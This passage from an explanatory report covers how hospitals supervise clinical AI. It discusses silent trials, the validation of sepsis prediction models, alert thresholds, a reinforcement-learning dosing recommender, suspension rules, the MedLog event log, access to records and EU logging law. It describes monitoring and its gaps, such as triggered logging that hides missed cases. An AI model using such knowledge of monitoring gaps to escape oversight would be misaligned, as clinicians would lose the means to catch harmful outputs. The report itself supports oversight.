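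A hazard list records how the system could hurt a patient, how staff would notice, and what would limit the harm. Some hazards come from missing data. Epic's current sepsis model gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report that about 30% of patients with sepsis at the University of Michigan met the definition within that gap. A supervisor who knows this will keep the nurses' ordinary sepsis checks for new arrivals. Other hazards come from the protocol for responding to the model. For example, an alert nearly led to fluids being given to Adam Hart's patient, whose kidneys were failing.

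### The silent trial

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the system on current patients' data without showing its outputs to the clinicians treating them, then compares the outputs with what happened. Old records are a poor substitute because staff have usually completed and corrected them before researchers get them, while a live system has to work with whatever data has arrived so far.

*The silent trial* (2022) describes an example from outside intensive care, a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, the same as chance, when the team ran it silently. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all shifted. After they corrected for this, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. The failure made more work for the team, but no doctor had acted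 on a wrong prediction.

Dutta and colleagues also ran a silent trial at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group that was deciding whether to use Epic's current sepsis model. They trained the model on about 250,000 of the group's past visits and then left it unchanged. From March to August 2024, it scored every adult in the hospitals every 15 minutes, and the records system stored the scores where clinicians could not see them. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues explain that intensive care patients are harder to rank because almost all of them are already very ill and have abnormal results. The hospital-wide AUROC of 0.89 therefore overstates how well the model performs in intensive care.

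Running the system silently also protects the test from treatment-altered outcomes, meaning outcomes changed by the care that a prediction prompted. If staff see an alert and treat the patient early enough to prevent sepsis, a correct warning looks false. A false warning can also look correct, because many definitions of sepsis require a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert that prompts those orders can help the patient meet the definition.

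The trial's main use for later supervision is to provide a baseline. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) lists the figures a silent deployment can provide, including calibration, alert frequency, positive predictive value and results for different patient groups. If the model raised four alerts a day during the trial, an analyst can recognise nine a day as a change. Hospitals can also use the results in formal safety documents. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities* reports that a silent phase in an NHS project informed the system's settings and its safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

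A silent trial cannot show whether nurses will respond to the alerts, or whether patients will be better off if they do.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on their own hospital's patients. Their 2021 study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covered 38,455 hospitalisations, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

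The Michigan team counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within the range Epic recommended. At that setting the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It correctly flagged the other 843, so its positive predictive value was 12%. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have improved.

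The gap between the two AUROCs came largely from what each side measured. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and timed its onset by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one. He added that clinicians miss some cases of sepsis, and a model trained to predict the cases they recognise may miss the same patients.

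Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined the timing problem in 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. When they included every score up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87 and the model caught 79% of cases. When they included only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis, the AUROC was 0.62. When they also excluded scores from after a clinician had ordered a relevant test or treatment, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, and the model caught 20% of cases with a positive predictive value of 5%.

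Version 1 used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Ordering them could therefore raise a patient's score, and the model would then alert the doctor to sepsis that the doctor already suspected. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal definition.

The figure of 0.47 comes from a harsh test, because the first order was often for lactate, a blood test that doctors also use for other reasons. But the AUROC was still just 0.53 when Kamran and colleagues removed only the scores from after a blood culture, which is a much clearer sign that someone suspected infection. A hospital testing a warning model therefore needs to compare the time of each alert with the time staff first acted.

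In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it. The table shows the results with each site's threshold set to catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold score | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
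| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. On the same patients, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. When Wong and colleagues removed scores produced after clinicians had begun to act, the second version still had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, an improvement on the failure that Kamran and colleagues found.

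Even so, at least 74% of flagged patients at each site did not have sepsis, and the thresholds varied widely. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases. The system performed worse at the two sites made up only of specialist referral centres, where patients are more complex. That fits the low intensive care figure from Mass General Brigham, although Wong and colleagues did not analyse intensive care separately.

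Staff at these four systems could see the alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders that define sepsis and so inflated the measured accuracy. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, so this effect was probably small. The study did not measure whether the new model reduced deaths.

Many hospitals still don't have the improved version. Epic said that by August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. A meta-analysis of studies mostly on Epic's older models found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that its current model allows local tuning, and that it too advises customers to test models on their own patients.

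### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Sepsis Watch, a model that Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina have used since 2018, seems to have generalised better to other hospitals than Epic's first version. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health in Ohio in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*. Its AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, although its developers had trained it on Duke patients from 2014 and 2015.

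This test was easier in some ways because the researchers, several of them from Duke, used old records and looked only at the first 36 hours of visits that began in an emergency department. Sepsis that begins later in a hospital stay is harder to predict. An earlier draft, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, also gives positive predictive values of 16% to 24% at thresholds that caught 60% of cases. These are close to the 13% to 26% for Epic's second version, though the two studies define and count sepsis differently. For a nurse in Ohio, most alerts would still be false despite the high AUROC.

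Despite its success in Ohio, it still needs to be tested in the next hospital, because nobody could have known beforehand that it would transfer and Epic's first model would not. Many hospitals skip that test. Wong and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of a 2023 national survey, *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals*, by Nong and colleagues. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients' data, and only 44% had checked for bias. A hospital could answer yes after checking one model once, so these figures probably overstate how many test every model they install.

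### Choosing the alert threshold

A lower threshold catches more cases but produces more false alerts. According to the draft of the Ohio study, at a threshold of 0.1 Sepsis Watch would have sent 147 alerts a day in Summa's largest emergency department and caught nearly every case, but staff would have had to check about 47 alerts to find each one. At 0.6 it would have sent 29 alerts a day and caught 84% of cases, with one alert in five correct. (Elsewhere the draft gives 7 alerts a day for the same department at the same precision, but 29 is much more plausible given about 166 visits a day.) Valan and colleagues recommend setting the final threshold after a silent trial in which front-line clinicians check whether the model flags the right patients.

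In an example of that choice with invented figures, the 20-bed unit runs its model silently for 100 days and admits 400 patients, 40 of whom develop sepsis. An analyst then replays the stored scores at two thresholds and counts a case as caught if an alert came in the 12 hours before sepsis began.

| | Threshold 15 | Threshold 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per day | 12 | 4 |
| Total alerts in 100 days | 1,200 | 400 |
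| Cases caught | 34 | 26 |
| Cases missed | 6 | 14 |
| Alerts per case caught | 35 | 15 |
| Review time per day, at 5 minutes per alert | 60 minutes | 20 minutes |

The lower threshold catches eight more cases and adds 800 alerts. That is 100 extra alerts, or more than eight hours of staff time, for each additional case.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happened to those eight patients. The unit can learn this from the silent trial because nobody treating them saw the alerts. If doctors had already started antibiotics promptly in six of them, the lower threshold could have helped only two, and each would have taken about 33 hours of review. The unit should then choose 30, since its nurses could do more good with that time. If all eight waited hours for antibiotics, 15 looks much better. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in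 mortality.

Forty cases are also too few to measure the model's sensitivity precisely. Catching 26 of 40 is 65%, but the true sensitivity at that setting could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. A small unit may have to run its trial for longer or pool its results with similar units.

The way researchers count alerts can also affect how well a system appears to perform. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently, without local tuning, in three hospitals around Boston. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. When they counted each hospital stay once, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every correct one. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one, when they checked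 hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Staff receive alerts one at a time, so the second count is closer to what they would experience.

When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think the muting that followed early false alerts blocked later correct ones. Wong and colleagues found that muting alerts for eight hours substantially reduced their number, but most of the remaining alerts were false. A hospital that plans to mute alerts therefore has to include muting in its silent trial, because otherwise it will test a different system from the one its staff will use.

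A single threshold can also produce very different false-alert rates in different groups of patients. In the same Boston hospitals, the model flagged about 32% of patients over 69 who never developed sepsis, but fewer than 1% of those under 34. This partly reflects the higher risk in older people, but nurses on a unit full of older patients would still get far more false alerts than the hospital average. The committee should know that before it approves one threshold for everyone.

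### A treatment recommender: the AI Clinician

A hospital can test a warning by checking whether the predicted event happens. A recommended dose is harder to test, because if the doctor gives a different one, nobody knows what the recommended dose would have done.

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London developed to suggest doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for sepsis. Too little of either can leave the organs short of blood, and too much can also cause serious harm. Specialists still disagree about the right balance.

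The developers trained the software on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients with sepsis, from a database of Boston admissions between 2001 and 2012. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how the software divides each stay into four-hour blocks and assigns the patient in each block to one of 750 states. Each state groups patients whose recorded condition is similar. In each state, the software chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

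It learns by reinforcement learning. Survival at 90 days earns a reward and death a penalty, but both come long after most of the doses, so the algorithm has to pass the credit backwards. It keeps a value for every pair of state and dose, usually written Q(s, a), and repeatedly moves that value towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is any immediate reward, s′ is the state the patient reached next, the "max" picks the best dose there, and γ is a number just below 1 that slightly discounts later rewards. Suppose a patient received a low vasopressor dose and moved to a state whose best dose has a value of 60. If γ is close enough to 1 to ignore, the algorithm moves the value of the low dose in the first state towards 60. After many passes through the records, it recommends the dose with the highest value in each state.

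The records cannot prove that the resulting policy is safe, partly because doctors give the highest doses of vasopressors to the sickest patients. If the records omit what worried the doctor, a high dose can appear to have caused a death that was due to the illness. Someone who trusted the data too much might then withhold vasopressors from the patients who need them.

There are also too few patients who received the treatment the policy would have recommended. Researchers try to estimate a policy's results from old records by giving more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what it recommends, a method called off-policy evaluation. If doctors chose the recommended dose one time in five, independently in each block, the chance that a patient received it in all six blocks of a single day would be (1/5)⁶, or 1 in 15,625, which is about one patient among 17,083. Real choices aren't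 independent, and the chance is much higher where the policy agrees with common practice. But a policy that only repeats common practice offers little benefit, and there is the least evidence about the recommendations that differ from it.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and the literature to define four decisions that are probably dangerous, then counted how often doctors and the AI Clinician made them. This was a more modest approach than trying to show that the software's doses were best. The pressures are in millimetres of mercury, and about 65 is a traditional minimum target for the average pressure in the arteries.

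| Hazard | When it applies | How often doctors did it in that situation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving low blood pressure untreated | Pressure below 55; no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor despite high pressure | Pressure above 95 | 2.5% |
| No fluid despite signs of low blood volume | Arterial pressure 55 or less, and low pressure in the central veins | 54% |
| Maximum fluid in a patient who already has too much | Normal or high arterial pressure, high pressure in the central veins, and more than 10 litres of fluid retained | 37% |

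The software chose the hazardous option less often than the doctors in three of the four situations, though in the third the difference could have been due to chance. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision in the records. For example, if leaving a low blood pressure untreated had a target of 60, the penalty would lower it to 30, and a low dose of vasopressor might then score higher. The retrained software recommended low doses of vasopressor more often.

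Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made one of the four hazardous decisions 21,489 times, the original software 20,079 times and the retrained software 18,929 times. The retrained software made them 12% less often than the doctors did.

This does not show that the software is safer than a doctor. As Festor and colleagues acknowledge, doctors may have had reasons that the records leave out. They may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and a patient with a brain injury may need high blood pressure. The comparison also covers only four kinds of error, which the researchers chose in advance, so it could miss a mistake no doctor would make.

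The remaining 18,929 hazardous recommendations matter for setting limits because a penalty makes the algorithm less likely to recommend a dangerous dose but doesn't forbid it. If a hospital can define a hazard precisely enough to penalise it, it can also add a fixed rule outside the model that withholds the recommendation and leaves the decision to a doctor. The hazard list then gives the bedside supervisor a specific reason to stop and look, and the system supervisor can count how often the rule applies.

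In a related project led from the University of York, *Safety-driven design of machine learning for sepsis treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) addressed sudden changes in vasopressor dose. A system that sets a new dose every four hours could go from almost nothing to the maximum in one step, and the patient's blood pressure could rise or fall dangerously. The team derived safety requirements from a model of the clinical workflow, then redesigned a reinforcement learning system to meet them. A limit on the size of each dose change helps supervision because a nurse can check it at the pump without understanding the model.

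Both projects relied on past records, and Festor and colleagues describe the original AI Clinician as a proof of concept rather than a tool ready for real patients. Researchers have tested in simulation whether doctors reject deliberately unsafe AI doses, but this tested the doctors more than the dosing policy.

A silent trial would be a sensible next step for such a system. It could show whether data arrive in time, how often a recommendation breaks a safety rule, and how far the recommended doses differ from those doctors give. Researchers would still need a randomised trial, with doctors free to refuse any dose, to show whether patients do better on the recommended doses.

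### Writing the conditions for suspension

The hospital can use the numbers from the silent trial to decide in advance when to suspend a system. Suppose the 20-bed unit chooses the threshold of 30, which gives an average of 4 alerts a day, or 28 a week. If alerts arrived independently, weekly totals would typically vary by about 5 either way, and a total above 44 would be very rare. Real alerts cluster, because one deteriorating patient can set off several, so the unit should check a limit of 44 against the 14 weeks of its own trial.

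Too few alerts can also signal a fault. If the system averages four alerts a day, a day with none would happen by chance about once every eight weeks, but three in a row would almost never happen. A broken data feed is the more likely explanation, and staff could easily mistake it for a quiet spell.

The unit's written conditions might be:

- The doctor on duty switches the alerts off at once if a laboratory or monitor feed fails, or if the model flags most of the unit.
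- The clinical lead investigates within a day if weekly alerts exceed 44 or if three days pass without one, and suspends the model if nobody can find the cause.
- The clinical lead suspends the model after any serious harm in which an alert may have played a part, until a review is complete.
- The hospital's AI committee suspends any version that it has not approved.

The last condition is essential for an adaptive system, because a silent trial tests only the version that ran. After a retuning, the hospital needs to test the new version silently while the approved one stays in use. If a system learned continuously, its trial results would stop applying without a distinct retuning to prompt a new test, so the hospital would have to limit how far the system's outputs could change before someone tested it again.

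Hospitals should agree on these conditions before launch, because suspending the system becomes harder once staff rely on its alerts. Wong and colleagues would ideally have run both versions of the Epic model silently at the same time, but the four health systems depended on their alerts for patient care and could not turn them off for the test.

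## Records and access a supervisor needs

A hospital can suspend an unapproved version of a model only if somebody can see which version is running. Anyone investigating a harmful recommendation has to establish which version produced it, what data the model received, what appeared on the screen, who saw it, what they did next and what happened to the patient.

Hospitals' electronic health records already have an audit log, which shows who opened or changed a patient's chart and when. Managers can use it to catch staff reading charts they have no reason to open, and researchers use it to study how clinicians work. But Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) point out in *A global log for medical AI* that audit logs do not capture the use of AI models.

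Suppose a treatment recommender suggests raising a patient's dose of noradrenaline, and the doctor decides against it. The audit log would show the doctor opening the chart, and the chart would show an unchanged dose. Neither would record the recommendation, so nobody could count the doctor's decision as an override. If the doctor had accepted the recommendation, the chart would show a higher dose under the doctor's name, with no mention of the software.

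### The nine fields of MedLog

An event log fills this gap by recording each use of a model. Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a standard format for such logs, in a paper they posted in 2025 and revised in 2026. They based it on syslog, the format that computers and network equipment use to report events to a central server. Each time a person or a program runs a model, MedLog creates one record with nine fields.

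The table shows a record for the noradrenaline example, with invented details. The recommender runs every 30 minutes. At 02:10 the patient's average arterial pressure reading has fallen to 54 millimetres of mercury, well below the usual target of 65. The reading is about 13 too low because someone has lowered the bed without lowering the pressure sensor. Doses are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

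| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Time, record number, server, version of the log format | Record 48213; 14 March, 02:10; unit server |
| Model | Name and version, with references to documents on its testing and training data | Vasopressor recommender 3.2, site settings of 1 March |
| User | The person or program that ran the model | Automatic job, every 30 minutes |
| Target | The patient or other subject of the output | Patient 0731 |
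| Inputs | The data the model received | Pressure 54 at 02:09; noradrenaline 0.10; lactate 2.4 at 21:30 |
| Artifacts | Intermediate results, uncertainty, saved states of the model | Value of staying at 0.10: 61; value of 0.15: 66; model state saved at midnight |
| Outputs | What the model produced for people to see | "Raise noradrenaline to 0.15" |
| Outcomes | What clinicians did and what happened to the patient | Dr B opens the recommendation at 02:12; nurse moves the sensor at 02:15 and pressure reads 67; Dr B rejects the recommendation at 02:16; pressure stays above 65 until 06:10 |
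| Feedback | Ratings or comments from users | "Sensor too high. Pressure was fine." |

The most important part of the log is the inputs the software received. If a nurse later corrects a blood pressure reading in the chart from 54 to 67, anyone who reads only the chart will see that the software recommended a higher dose for a patient with normal pressure. If the log keeps the original reading, an investigator can see that the recommendation was a reasonable response to a wrong number, and will check the sensor before looking for a fault in the model.

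The user field identifies the person or process that ran the model. In intensive care that is often an automatic job, so the field does not show which clinician saw the result. Noori and colleagues suggest adding traces from the health record's audit log to the outcomes field, which is where the example's time for Dr B comes from. They acknowledge that tying an output to one clinician is harder in hospital teams than in outpatient clinics.

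The log also has to record what a model calculated separately from what it displayed. At the University Hospital of Bern in Switzerland, an early-warning model called BEACON mutes further alarms for a while after each one, and for longer if the patient stays at high risk. The screen can therefore show different things for two patients with the same score, and the Bern log stores the score and the alarm separately.

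Outcomes are the hardest field to fill in. They may come months later or be stored in another database, and an outcome that follows an action was not necessarily caused by it. If Dr B had raised the dose at 02:40 without opening the recommendation, the two doses might have matched only because Dr B and the AI were both responding to the same low reading. Noori and colleagues recommend recording how strong each link is, so that an analyst does not count a coincidence of timing as an accepted recommendation.

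Hospitals with few resources can start with the header, model and output fields. These show which version ran and how often it raised an alert, but an intensive care unit also needs the inputs. Without them, nobody could have traced the error to the sensor.

### Failed runs and saved states

Software assembles each record from a series of messages. The first, sent when the model starts, contains the header, model, user, target and inputs. A second adds the artifacts and outputs a moment later. Further messages carry the same record number and add outcomes and feedback as they arrive. In the example, Dr B's rejection would arrive six minutes after the model ran, and the patient's later blood pressure after four hours. The model should not have to wait for the log, because a slow log could delay an alert.

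The first message goes out before the model produces any output, so a run that crashes still leaves a record with inputs but no output. A supervisor who sees three days without alerts can check whether the model ran normally without triggering an alert or kept failing. If the automatic job never starts the model, there is no record, so somebody also has to compare the number of records with the number expected. A model that runs every five minutes should leave 288 records per patient per day.

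The version number and inputs are usually enough to reproduce a locked model's output, but not that of an adaptive system that keeps learning under the same version number. If the recommender updates itself every night but remains "version 3.2", an investigator who re-enters the 14 March inputs on 20 March might get a recommendation of 0.12 instead of 0.15, and could wrongly conclude that the log was faulty or that someone had misread the screen. MedLog's artifacts field can therefore hold a saved state of the model from when it produced the output, including any memory it had built up.

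The hospital can save that state once per update and have each record refer to the right copy. If a saved state takes 50 megabytes and the model updates nightly, a year of states takes about 18 gigabytes. Copying the state into every record would take nearly 100 gigabytes a day at the rate Bern creates records. The system supervisor should occasionally run some logged inputs through an old state and check that the outputs match those in the log, because a saved state that nobody can run is useless in an investigation.

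### How much to keep

Noori and colleagues tested MedLog in four deployments, two of them in intensive care. In the other two, a language model extracted data for reports on sepsis care in San Diego, and a model made by Epic predicted which patients in New York would miss appointments.

| Deployment | Patients | Days | Records | Records per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetanus severity, Ho Chi Minh City | 15 | 289 | 3,406 | 12 |
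| Sepsis reporting, San Diego | 60 | 89 | 3,766 | 42 |
| Organ failure warnings, Bern | 212 | 114 | 223,840 | 1,963 |
| Missed appointments, New York | 791,319 | 244 | 2,914,264 | 11,944 |

The number of records depends more on how often a model runs than on how many patients it covers. Bern had about 1,056 records per patient and New York fewer than four. The protocol's designers ran these tests, which show that hospitals can keep such a log but not that it makes care safer.

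A hospital can log every run, a random sample of runs, or only runs that meet a condition, such as a high risk score. Random sampling saves space but weakens the evidence about small groups. In New York, evening appointments accounted for only 2,122 of 2.9 million records. The model predicted that 31.7% of those patients would miss their appointment, and 58.5% did. A 1% sample would have contained about 21 evening records, with perhaps 12 missed appointments where the model predicted 7. An analyst checking dozens of groups could easily have dismissed that difference as chance.

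Risk-triggered logging creates a worse problem for early-warning models because it omits the patients the model failed to flag. In Ho Chi Minh City, the system created a record only when the model gave a probability above 50%. Anyone using such a log alone can study false alarms but cannot count the patients who deteriorated without an alert. Noori and colleagues warn that triggered logging favours cases that people already recognise as unusual, and may hide failures that develop slowly. The Bern team found a serious fault in which risk scores fell as laboratory results got older. The fault appeared in the low scores that a triggered log would leave out.

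Storage cost is a poor reason to accept these gaps in an early-warning model. BEACON's two models work from about 900 calculated numbers, which take up roughly 7 kilobytes per run at eight bytes each. A 20-bed unit running such a model every five minutes for each bed would create about 2.1 million records a year, totaling about 15 gigabytes. Noori and colleagues expect a whole hospital's AI logs to take gigabytes to terabytes a day, but much of that would come from images and from language models that make many calls for a single task.

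The unit should log every run of its early-warning model. It can keep only a sample of bulky artifacts, such as a language model's full reasoning, though these are worth keeping in full during a pilot and after each update, when an unfamiliar fault is most likely. The team whose performance the log measures should not decide alone what goes into it. Noori and colleagues note that narrower logging criteria can reduce the number of recorded adverse events without making anyone safer.

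Some AI use will not appear in any hospital log. A doctor who pastes a patient's results into a chatbot on a personal phone leaves no record that a supervisor can check.

### Who needs access

The people who supervise a system need different parts of its records, and different things get in their way.

| Who | What they need | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside supervisor | This patient's output, the data behind it and the age of those data, within seconds | Crowded screens; vendors who treat the inputs as a trade secret |
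| System supervisor | Every run for every patient, including runs without an alert, with outcomes | Patient privacy; storage cost; clinicians' fear of surveillance |
| Outside auditor | Records without names, the history of versions, a way to rerun the model | Trade secrecy; privacy law; the hospital's fear of lawsuits |
| Manufacturer | Inputs, outputs and outcomes of suspected errors at all its customers' sites | Patient privacy; hospitals that want to keep valuable data |
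| Regulator | Logs, test results, training data and occasionally source code | Incomplete or deleted logs; trade secrecy |

Clinicians have reason to worry about who reads the log. The example record shows when Dr B rejected a recommendation, and a manager could use thousands of such records to rank doctors by how often they override the software. Doctors who expected this might accept doubtful recommendations to protect their figures, and the log would then record them as agreeing when they did not. The labels can also be unfair. The Vietnamese system classed an alert as "handled" if a clinician interacted with it and "ignored" otherwise. If a doctor saw an alert and went straight to the patient without touching the screen, the system would class the alert as "ignored".

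Noori and colleagues advise hospitals to present the log as a tool for learning and to give clinicians a strong voice in governing it. A firm rule would probably reassure people more. For example, the system supervisor could see job titles instead of names in routine reviews, with names revealed only in a formal investigation of harm. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, hospitals in the European Union will also have to tell affected staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but the article does not give staff a veto.

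Patient privacy also limits access, because a useful record contains much of what is in the chart. One safeguard is to store a reference to each measurement instead of a copy, as the Bern team did. The database then has to preserve original values. Otherwise, if a nurse corrects the reading of 54 to 67, the reference will lead only to 67 and the evidence will be lost. For outside researchers, the Bern team replaced patients' identities with codes, encrypted the data and moved them to a secure computing environment at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. An auditor could work in a similar environment without taking any records away.

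Noori and colleagues also suggest keeping MedLog separate from the legal medical record, with the outputs that influenced care stored in the chart. This reduces the number of people who can see the log, but could make it harder for an injured patient to obtain. They also propose letting patients download traces of the AI used in their care, which would partly address this access problem.

Vendors have some reason to worry about trade secrets. With enough pairs of inputs and outputs, a competitor could train an imitation of a model, and an attacker might work out whether a particular patient's data had been used to train it. Those attacks generally need many records, while a doctor asking why the software recommended 0.15 needs only one. Vendors can therefore reasonably ask for controls on bulk copies of a log, but secrecy is a weak reason to hide the inputs from the clinician at the bedside.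 Employees of Epic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft co-wrote MedLog, so not everyone in the industry opposes such records.

### What contracts must secure

A hospital can collect part of the log without the vendor's help by placing software between its own systems and the model to record each request and reply. This software cannot capture the model's internal state unless the vendor supplies it, and is of little use for a model sealed inside a ventilator.

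A hospital depends on the vendor to keep an accurate record of the model's version. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, warn that hospitals may not know when a vendor has updated a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If the vendor keeps the same product name, the hospital's log will record the two versions as one.

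The hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs, so the contract should secure:

- notice of every change to the model, including any language model that another company supplies, with a new identifier each time
- complete records of the hospital's own use, in a format its analysts can read, and within a day after a serious incident
- old versions and saved states for as long as the hospital keeps its logs, with a way to rerun them
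- permission to show the records to auditors and regulators
- a full copy of the records when the contract ends or the vendor closes.

In return, the hospital can promise not to use the records to copy the model. Noori and colleagues recommend such agreements, along with technical safeguards against reverse engineering. If a vendor still refuses to identify its versions, the hospital cannot tell which version it is supervising and should buy a different system.

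### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, so a maker of medical AI could argue that a log with far fewer than MedLog's nine fields complies.

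Technical standards may eventually settle what such a log should contain. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and a European one had gone out for comment. By October 2026, the only published standard that gave makers a presumption of compliance with the Act's high-risk rules covered quality management, according to an updated briefing by the European Parliament's research service, *AI Act* (2025).

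Hospitals must keep the logs that are under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* sets out the same minimum for makers. If the logs are on the vendor's servers, the vendor has the duty to keep them. Neither rule entitles the hospital to a copy, so the contract has to provide that right.

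Six months is a short time for an intensive care unit to keep records. A family may complain a year after a death, and comparing this winter's alerts with last winter's requires more than 12 months of records. But European data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than their purpose requires. A hospital could keep bulky artifacts for six months, full records for two years and anonymous summaries for longer, and write down the reason for each period.

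Regulators will have stronger rights than hospitals. *Article 21*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act, lets them obtain logs that a maker controls if they give reasons for the request. The European Commission's *Article 74* also gives them full access to a maker's documentation and its training and testing data, where their work requires it. They can see source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. This restriction should matter little for most bedside errors, because the inputs and the saved state are more informative than the code.

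For AI in medical devices, these duties may change before they take effect in 2028. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that most such devices will have to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's device law. But in December 2025 the Commission proposed making device law the main framework and applying the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent.

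HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies to identifiable patient information in a hospital's AI log as it does to the rest of the chart. It governs how the hospital protects that information but does not require the log to include the model's version, inputs or outputs. A hospital that wants those fields has to specify them itself.

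## Catching a wrong recommendation at the bedside

The bedside supervisor must stop a harmful dose before the patient receives it, and may have only a minute or two to decide whether a recommendation suits the patient. An event log can help explain a harmful dose after it has been given.

### Checking one recommendation

Suppose a treatment recommender suggests raising a man's noradrenaline from 0.10 to 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute. He has sepsis from an infected heart valve, and the valve leaks, so some of the blood his heart pumps out flows back at every beat. Noradrenaline can make the leak worse. A doctor can check the recommendation in four steps:

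1. Form a judgement. The doctor examines the man, reads the chart and decides what dose she would give without the software, say 0.10.
2. Compare it with the output. The software recommends twice as much.
3. Look for what the model cannot see. She checks that the pressure sensor is at the right height and that the laboratory results are recent. She also knows about the leaking valve from a heart scan, which the software does not receive.
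4. Decide. She can accept the dose, change it (to 0.12, for instance, with another look in 15 minutes), reject it or ask a colleague.

The doctor needs a reason to think the software is mistaken, because the comparison alone does not show whether she or the software is wrong. Here, the leaking valve is a good reason. If she finds no reason and the difference is large, she should ask someone.

### Approving a dose and interrupting a device

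If the doctor spends ten minutes with another patient, a wrong dose suggested by a recommender stays on the screen pending approval, but a closed-loop pump would already be giving that dose.

The clinician can interrupt the pump only after noticing the change through the display, an alarm or the patient's condition. People also tend to need a stronger reason to interrupt than to disagree. A doctor who would have chosen 0.10 may let a pump run at 0.12. A low number of interruptions therefore does not show that clinicians agree with a device.

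### The Imperial College simulation

Probably the most realistic test of bedside checking in intensive care comes from Imperial College London, which also developed the AI Clinician. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a mock ward with a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each saw six patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials.

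In each trial, the doctor assessed the patient, prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, and said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague. A screen then showed an AI recommendation, and the doctor could revise the prescription. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They asked separately whether the doctor agreed with it, because a doctor can dislike a dose without thinking it dangerous.

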